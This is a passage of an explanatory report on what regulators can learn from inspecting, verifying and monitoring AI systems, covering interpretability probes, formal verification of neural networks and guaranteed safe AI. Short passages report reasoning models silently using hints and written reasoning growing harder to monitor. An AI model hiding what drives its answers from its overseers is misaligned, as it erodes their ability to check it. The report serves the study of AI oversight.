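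The three methods agree if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, as a plain GAM does. *InstaSHAP* (2025) therefore suggests training a GAM on the same data as the black box. If the GAM is as accurate, people can generally trust SHAP's explanations on that dataset, but they should be wary if it is much less accurate. By this test, explanations are most trustworthy where a regulator could approve the GAM instead. *InstaSHAP* reports an extremely large gap in accuracy between the two kinds of model for images and text.

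Experts can also trust explanations too much. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) cites a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists over-trusted the output of explanation tools, especially widely used ones. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) warn in *Beyond Explainability* that explanations can be manipulated. Inspection also cannot find some hidden behaviours.

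### Looking inside neural networks

Other researchers try to understand how the neural network works internally. Each layer of a language model produces thousands of numbers as the model processes text. A "feature" is a pattern in these numbers that tends to appear when the text involves a particular concept, such as a medical emergency. A "circuit" is a group of connected parts that carries out one piece of the computation. To extract features, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's numbers from a small selection of patterns. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, accept that features and circuits can help predict a model's behaviour, but argue that this evidence should not determine whether a system is approved.

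Somebody also has to decide what each feature means. *DECODE* (2026), which describes a tool for checking these interpretations, points out that there is no correct answer to compare them with, even when an expert makes them. It therefore recommends pooling the judgments of several experts. A feature labeled "deception" may still respond to something else, even if everyone who examined it agreed on the label.

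*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports growing concern that much interpretability research has had little practical impact. It argues that researchers should judge a finding by whether it helps someone make a concrete decision or change a system.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran a test of this sort on 400 short medical cases. Physicians had judged that 144 involved a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, detected 65 of the 144, or 45%. Basu and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. The probe reached an AUC of 98.2%. They describe the difference as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model represented internally and what it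 put in its answers.

That figure is hard to interpret because it subtracts one kind of measure from another. The 45% is the share of hazards the model detected, whereas an AUC measures how well the probe ranks cases. The 45% is also too low, because Basu and colleagues searched the model's answers for keywords and their list missed some advice to contact the patient's doctor. A better search raised the share to 73%.

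The choice of cases may also have inflated the probe's AUC. A physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while most of the harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether the physician wrote a case would have an AUC of about 0.83.

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the models' internal numbers. The results don't depend on the disputed gap. Besides Qwen, they used Steerling-8B, a language model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts.

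| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppress random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Set 20 hazard-related features in Qwen to their level in detected cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push Qwen's internal state strongly towards that of detected cases | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

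Changing the hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B worked no better than changing random ones. Nearly all the concepts had values close to zero, and Basu and colleagues concluded that they contributed very little to the model's internal state. A regulator who read the list of named concepts would have learned little about how the model reached its answers. The strong intervention on Qwen did help, but the model still missed 60 of the 79 hazards it had missed before.

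Basu and colleagues tested small models on a single task. They also trained their sparse autoencoder on only the 400 cases, so a better-trained one might find more useful features. They suggest using a probe as an alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. A hospital could use such an alarm without understanding the model, but it would need evidence that the alarm works on new patients.

### Written reasoning

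Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. An official can read this text without special tools, but it may not match what the model does. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1% to 9.1% of the items, depending on the model, the correct next step appeared in the reasoning, but the final decision did not follow it. Someone who checked only the reasoning could have judged these answers correct.

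A model's written reasoning can also leave out what determined its answer. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gave reasoning models hints, and the models often used a hint without mentioning it. If the reasoning mentions an improper shortcut, an inspector has found a problem, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that the model didn't take one.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor. An agency that relied on this text to check an earlier model would need to test again whether it reveals problems in the new one.

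### What an inspector can conclude

An inspector who finds a serious fault has grounds to refuse the model or ask for a repair. Finding no fault is less informative, to a degree that depends on the model. Anyone can read all of Rudin's three-rule list for predicting rearrest and confirm that race is not among its inputs, but reading every rule cannot show that the list is safe to act on. The asthma rule was short and clear, but a reader needed some medical knowledge to find it suspicious and some knowledge of hospital practice to explain it. With a large neural network, the inspector cannot read the whole model, so a fault may remain in a part that nobody has interpreted.

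Inspection is more useful to someone who wants to contest a particular decision, because a single relevant fault may be enough. In *People v Williams* (2020), the New York Court of Appeals ruled that a trial judge should not have admitted FST results without first holding a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the method. The ruling gave defendants a way to challenge the software, though it did not declare the software inaccurate.

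Two years later, the same court considered TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program. In *The People &c. v. John Wakefield*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), writing for the court, found no error in a lower court's refusal to give the defendant the source code, which meant he had to challenge the program's results without it.

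## What can be proved about an AI system?

A mathematical proof can rule out a fault across a whole neural network, even if nobody can interpret the network, but someone must first define the fault exactly.

A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. The user supplies the network, a set of permitted inputs and a description of a forbidden output, and the verifier looks for a permitted input that produces the forbidden output. If it shows that none exists, it reports the property as proved. If it finds one, it reports that input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Otherwise it reports "unknown", because it ran out of time or its method was too crude to decide.

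### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two units. Each unit subtracts one input from the other and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network adds the two results:

*f* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

The function max(0, *z*) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. A ReLU is active when *z* is positive and inactive when it outputs zero. Suppose a regulator requires that *f* never exceed 1.5.

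A tester would try many pairs of inputs, such as 0.9 and 0.2, which give an acceptable 0.7. Every other test would pass too, but infinitely many pairs would remain untried, and tests easily miss rare violations. If the limit were 0.99, inputs such as 1 and 0 would break it. Only one in 10,000 pairs would do so, so 1,000 random tests would miss them all about 90% of the time.

A verifier works with ranges instead of single points. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and upper bound for each unit. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so *f* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5. The method allows for both units to output 1 at once, which cannot happen because whenever one is active, the other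 outputs zero.

The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into cases. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second unit outputs zero and *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ is smaller, the first unit outputs zero and *f* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every permitted input, so the property holds. Researchers call this combination of splitting and bounding "branch and bound".

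One split was enough here because it settled both units. In a larger network, each undecided unit may need its own split, and each split can double the number of branches. Ten undecided units could produce 1,024 branches, and 300 could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check.

Better verifiers therefore try to avoid splits by using tighter bounds. One way is to enclose each unit between sloping lines instead of fixed numbers. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives

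*f* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, which completes the proof without any split. This doesn't always work, because the line lies above the unit's true output over most of the range, by as much as 0.5 when *z* is 0. These gaps build up over many layers, so verifiers for large networks usually need both lines and splits.

### Does a proof require exhaustive search?

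*AI Transparency*, an online essay, claims that only an exhaustive search over all inputs could prove a neural network safe, and that such a search is impossible in practice. The author calls this a personal intuition. As a general claim about proof, it is false, because the example above has infinitely many inputs, but its proof needs at most two cases.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. The proof uses a well-known type of puzzle, which asks whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Any such puzzle can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network, so a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would also solve all these puzzles quickly. In the worst case, a verifier may have to work through an enormous number of branches. But the number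 depends on how many units remain undecided, and real networks are often much easier than the worst case.

### The aircraft networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that helps pilots avoid mid-air collisions. ACAS Xu, a version of that system's planned successor, is designed for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of over two gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. The collision-avoidance network used as a test case in earlier sections is one of these networks.

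There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs, which are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can stay on course. The other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

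Engineers had already tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a fault could still lie between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore built a verifier, Reluplex, and used it on an early prototype of the networks. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities. It starts with trial values for every unit, lets some of them temporarily break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

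| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3. If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
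| 4. The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft behind it | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. If the difference in height is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
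| 8. If the difference in height is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
| 9. A nearby intruder changes the advice from "weak right" to "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" (a different network from property 6) | 1 | Proved |

In total, Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of network and property, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. Katz and colleagues decided that the violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may recommend a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had also suggested this error, and the researchers said retraining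 would address it.

The 41 proofs of property 1 took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits. That is a lot of computation, but the number of splits is tiny compared with the 2³⁰⁰ branches that 300 units could produce in theory.

The proofs also covered narrow situations. In property 3, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost exactly ahead, and both aircraft are flying at more than 950 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. The proof doesn't cover an intruder 5,000 feet away, when a turn would be more useful. Property 7 covered the network's full range of distances, directions and speeds, but Reluplex could not prove or disprove it.

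Katz and colleagues also tested "local robustness", which means that small changes to a particular input never change the network's choice. They tested five inputs, varying the size of the permitted change. At one input, no change of up to 0.025 in each (rescaled) number could alter the network's choice, but some change of up to 0.05 could. Most proofs about image networks are proofs of local robustness.

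### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, seven tools appeared in the final ranking, and 16 sets of problems counted towards the main track, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets. Each problem, or "instance", consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how many of the main track's 3,373 instances each tool settled. The leading tools were:

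| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Share of instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, also won in 2025. It combines sloping-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Two researchers had an AI system, Claude Code, write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months.

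Progress on verifying the aircraft networks has been fast. The competition checks the ten properties in 186 combinations of property and network, including all five on which Reluplex ran out of time. Three tools each settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination.

Research teams propose the problems, often design them around what verifiers can handle, and vote on which ones count. Some are easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 46% of the instances. The 94% is therefore not the chance that a verifier could settle a regulator's question about an arbitrary network.

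### Why size alone is misleading

The size of a network is usually given as its number of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. A large network can nevertheless be easier to verify than a small one, as α,β-CROWN's results show:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | Flight stays stable within a given region | 80 of 80 |
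| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 each | The ten properties above | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes to an image do not change its label | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The same | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Artificial test networks | 17,000 to 67 million | The output stays on one side of a given number | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels do not change the label | 18 of 18 |

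The verification tool PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties for VGGNet16 but none of those for the drone controller, although VGGNet16 has about 500,000 times as many parameters.

One reason is the size of the input region. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, so most ReLUs stay either active or inactive across that region and the verifier has few to split. The drone properties, by contrast, cover a whole region of flight states. The number of inputs also matters. The artificial test networks have only two, so a verifier can divide the input square into smaller pieces instead of splitting ReLUs.

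The type of calculation also matters. A transformer, the design behind most language models, multiplies values that depend on the input, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The vision transformer problems already used networks much smaller than usual, with one standard component replaced to make verification easier.

Even two networks that always give the same answers can differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, one of the sets of problems, rewrites an existing network so that more of its units are undecided. This gives a verifier more work to do but doesn't change the network's answers.

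Training can make a network easier to verify, but sometimes less accurate. Another set uses image classifiers that researchers trained for provable robustness. One type labelled 84% of ordinary test images correctly. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. When the researchers trained the same type to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255, ordinary accuracy fell to 57% and the proved share to 35%.

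General-purpose models are much further from being verifiable. Qwen 2.5 7B, the small language model from the medical test in the last section, has over seven billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGGNet16 and roughly 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers. Verification is also harder because the model uses the transformer's multiplications in many layers, accepts almost any text, and writes long answers in which each word affects the next. A proof would also need an exact description of the forbidden output, and no one has one for "instructions for making a poison". None of the problems that Ladner and colleagues describe concerns the text a language model writes.

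The closest is safeNLP, which involves recognising certain questions, such as a user asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. The property to be proved is that the network correctly classifies every list within a box around the lists for a sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662, though some of those may be lists that no real sentence would produce. The proofs cover only the small network, and the language model could turn a new paraphrase into a list outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

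### Transparent models that are easy to verify

Some of the transparent models described earlier need no specialised verifier. A decision tree gives the same answer to every input that reaches the same leaf. To prove that a loan tree never refuses an applicant with a certain record, an official finds the leaves that such an applicant could reach and checks that none of them is a refusal. The seven-leaf tree on the FICO data would need at most seven checks. A model that adds up hundreds of trees is much harder to verify, because the possible combinations of leaves multiply, much like the branches in a neural network.

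Proofs about scorecards are easier still. Every item on the seizure card adds points, so reading the six point values is enough to prove that ticking another box never lowers the score, without trying all 64 combinations of answers.

In a generalised additive model, if each input can take any value in its own range, the highest possible score is simply the sum of the highest points on the inputs' curves:

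max score = *b* + max *f*₁ + max *f*₂ + … + max *f*ₖ

This is interval bound propagation again, but here it gives the exact answer. It failed in the worked example because both units used the same two inputs and could not reach their maximums together. In a plain additive model, each input affects only one curve, so all the curves can reach their maximums at once. If every curve also rises steadily, setting every input to its highest value gives the highest score, so a single calculation is enough.

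An official could also check a rule such as "a history of asthma must never lower the predicted risk" by looking at one curve. The model gets harder to check when it includes terms for pairs of inputs, because one input can then appear in several terms. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues included such terms.

These proofs cover only what happens after the model receives its inputs. A proof about the seizure card does not cover a neurologist's mistakes in reading the brain recording, and the safeNLP proofs do not cover the model that processes the sentence.

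### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, a competition for neural network verifiers, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, which its developer blames partly on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

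A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample, which does little harm because running the network exposes it. The organisers usually learn of a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers had already removed the images for which a standard search found a counterexample, and no tool found one in the rest, so a program that answered "proved" every time without doing any calculation would also have scored 200. ACT may still have a better method for these networks.

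For this reason, the competition includes problems made to test the verifiers themselves. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples hidden where standard searches tend to miss them. On SoundnessBench's 60 instances, α,β-CROWN got 59 right and one wrong, while NeuralSAT got eight wrong.

A tool can report that a property holds without having proved it. SobolBox, another competitor, looks for violations by sampling and then searching near the most extreme outputs, and it may report that the property holds if it finds none. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", meaning that they are not proofs, but the competition still credited it with 204 of them. An agency told that a system has been successfully verified should therefore ask which method was used.

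Rounding causes subtler errors. Most proofs assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives slightly more than 0.3, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. The network on an aircraft may therefore give slightly different outputs from the one in the proof.

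The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error at intervals and recalculated if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but they do not claim this for graphics processors.

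Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated limits, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the worked example, one tool could prove that *f* never exceeds 1, while another could offer *x*₁ = 1.0001 and *x*₂ = 0 as a counterexample, although 1.0001 is not a permitted input.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within its limits, and the organisers recalculate the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output falls in the forbidden region, the counterexample counts, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output misses that region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none. Ladner and colleagues admit that cases very close to the limit can still depend on details of the calculation.

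A regulator can avoid most of these borderline cases by asking for a margin. The proof that *f* is at most 1 leaves a margin of 0.5 below the limit of 1.5, far more than rounding could change the output of such a small network.

Bugs in the verifier need a different remedy, a proof certificate, which is a record of the proof that a second program can check. For the worked example, the certificate would list the two cases and the inequalities used in each. When *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₁ is at most 1 and *x*₂ is at least 0, so *f* is at most 1. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. It can be much simpler than the verifier and can use exact fractions. An agency that wrote its own checker would not have to trust the developer's verifier, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

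However, the certificate has to cover every branch, so it can be very long for a proof with thousands of splits, whereas a counterexample is just one input. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

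## Why does a verified system still need to be shown safe?

A clerk could check all 64 possible inputs to the seizure scorecard and still not know whether its predictions are accurate. Suppose patients at another hospital have half the odds of a seizure that the card predicts at every score. For a score of 3, the card gives a risk of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. At this hospital the odds would be 1 to 2, a risk of 33%, but the card would still pass all 64 checks. To find the error, someone would have to compare the predictions with what happened to patients there, as Struck and colleagues did at six centres.

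### What a proof leaves open

The safety of patients or passengers depends on several assumptions that a proof does not test. The table gives hypothetical examples of how each assumption could fail.

| What may be wrong | Seizure scorecard | Collision-avoidance network |
|---|---|---|
| The specification leaves something out | It requires that another tick never lower the risk, but not that the risks be accurate | It forbids "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is close and straight ahead, but allows a turn in the wrong direction |
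| The model of the world is false | Patients at the new hospital have fewer seizures at the same score | The other aircraft turns more sharply than the designers assumed |
| The input does not mean what people think | A neurologist mistakes a muscle twitch for an epileptic spike | A faulty sensor reports the wrong distance |
| The system in use differs from the one in the proof | Someone mistypes a point value in the hospital's software | The aircraft carries a later version of the network |
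| People use the system for something else | A doctor scores people who were never in hospital | An operator installs it on an aircraft that cannot turn as fast as it advises |

If all five assumptions hold, the proof rules out the harm. The chance of harm is therefore at most the sum of the chances that each assumption fails. If each assumption has a 1% chance of failing, a perfect proof still leaves a risk of up to 5%. A better verifier can't lower that figure, because it depends on facts about hospitals, sensors and people that the verifier doesn't check.

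A readable model makes some of these failures easier to notice. A doctor might spot a mistyped point value on the card, but the card doesn't show how often patients in another hospital have seizures.

### Bugs in verified software

Programmers were verifying ordinary software long before anyone verified a neural network, so there is some evidence about which assumptions fail in practice. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that its C code does what its specification requires. The proof assumed that several other things were correct:

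- the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the processor
- about 600 lines written in assembly language, which is closer to those instructions
- the code that starts the kernel
- the management of the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories
- the hardware itself

Later work removed the first assumption on some processors by checking the translated instructions directly. The others are harder to remove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. The verified code is still correct, but the memory no longer holds what that code wrote there.

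In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, files and operating system | 11 | A client could smuggle a second command into a request |
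| Specification | 3 | The specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 2 | When the prover crashed, the tool reported a successful proof |

The researchers also looked for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data, and found none. The proofs had worked, but only for the parts they covered. An inspector with limited time should therefore start with the code the proofs don't cover.

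Verified software can also withstand determined attackers. Between 2012 and 2017, the HACMS programme of DARPA, an American defence research agency, produced verified flight-control software for aircraft, including a manned helicopter. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that expert attackers could not break it. The main obstacle to wider use has been the effort required. Ammann reports that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

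AI is making proofs easier to produce. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general AI models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Another team used AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. That property is useful but doesn't fully specify what a compression library should do, since a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. As Ammann acknowledges, a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and getting those right for a real system remains hard.

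### Guaranteed safe AI

A verifier can prove that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in a given situation. To prove that two aircraft never collide, it would also need a description of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs of this second kind, about what happens after an AI system acts. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
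- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease. The specification would require the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin, and accept those with beneficial uses. For each sequence it accepted, the system would have to show that the risk of harmful use was below a cautious limit.

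The AI system can remain a black box in this approach, because the verifier may check each output without explaining how the system produced it. But people do need to understand the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be open to audit. A regulator would therefore still need a transparent world model, even if the AI system was opaque.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. A weak world model is a black-box simulator trained on data. A stronger one uses cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited, and an even stronger one has been proved consistent with the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with informal testing at level 1 and a proof that people can read and check themselves at level 10. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour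 it has not yet covered.

They also show how doubt about the world model could enter the guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves that the system meets its specification for *n* steps in the world model, and that at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. In the real world, the system should then meet the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. With one step per second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. A guarantee over a long period therefore needs an extremely accurate model. The alternative is to verify the system for a short period and then check it again before it continues.

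The proof provides no evidence for the value of ε, so somebody has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise ordinary road tests of self-driving cars because other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars. That change would also make a world model of those drivers less accurate, so the old value of ε would no longer apply.

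### Can anyone model biology and people?

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the most serious dangers. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone might require a simulation of the whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, although this weakens the guarantee. It can also be deliberately cautious. Supporters of the approach suggest checking whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make the DNA if one might. This would not require a simulated body. However, it would block some useful gene therapies and cover only one kind of danger, because DNA that codes for a toxin can be harmful without any virus.

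People are harder to model than proteins, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model instead contain a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier check the system against every one. For a self-driving car, the set might include every direction in which a pedestrian could step. If the set includes a pedestrian jumping in front of the car at the last moment, the car may have to crawl past everyone on the pavement to be provably safe. If the set leaves this out, the guarantee does not apply when a pedestrian does jump.

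They also reply that AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which means that accurate models of the world must be possible. But a model that an AI system has learned may be as unreadable as the system itself, in which case a regulator could not audit it.

They also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps regulators, who can ask an expert to examine a written assumption. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, so an applicant for approval would still need evidence for it.

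Good predictions are not enough to show that a system is safe. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know what would happen if visibility got worse or a sensor failed. Likewise, a hospital could not use the pneumonia models described earlier to predict what would happen to asthma patients without their usual intensive care.

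### Can anyone specify harm?

Even with a perfect world model, the verifier needs an exact definition of what to prevent. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this definition is difficult to write for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could use something measurable instead, such as the number of complaints, but a system that is good at reducing complaints may do so without reducing the harm.

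One of their answers is to specify the behaviour of the whole system. Nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision, so a car's specification can forbid collisions instead. They also suggest starting with narrower tasks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make listed pathogens or a computer that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. These specifications are much easier to write than a general ban on harm, and an agency could use them sooner. However, a list of pathogens would not include new ones.

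Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help people write better ones by finding cases where two drafts disagree. The first point is a good reason to fund their research alongside other approaches, but it doesn't help an agency that must decide now whether to approve a chatbot. Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI don't expect it to work for chatbots at all.

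Critics complain that supporters cite powerful general-purpose AI to argue that guarantees are necessary, but cite well-understood systems such as power grids to argue that guarantees are feasible. Supporters answer that securing power grids and other infrastructure would reduce the damage that a dangerous AI system, or a person using one, could do. That is plausible, but it supports protecting the infrastructure and does not show that the AI system is safe.

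### Do proofs reach the physical world?

A customer who buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof of safety cannot easily tell whether the machine matches the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a secret way around the controls. Checking is even harder with a chatbot on a remote server, because the user never sees the machine.

Dalrymple and colleagues would build such systems from simple, verified hardware. Each sensor or processor would come with a proof based on physics and would reveal any failure or tampering, for example by erasing its secret keys when someone opened it. Engineers would then combine these parts into larger systems and combine their proofs. This would require new hardware, and somebody would still have to confirm that factories had built it correctly. How outsiders can know that a proof belongs to the system in front of them is an open problem, according to Ammann's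 May 2026 research plan, *Safeguarded AI*.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that checks, while a self-driving car is in use, whether the assumptions in the world model still hold. If they don't, a simpler backup system takes over under a more limited specification. The monitor is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor can detect when the model is wrong. Critics object that a system with a real guarantee would not need a monitor, and the word "guaranteed" can indeed mislead someone who has not read the assumptions.

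### What ARIA's programme has produced

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes that the programme also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams were to develop methods to provide quantitative safety guarantees.

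That autumn, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund specialised AI systems that could use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the specialised systems to the tools.

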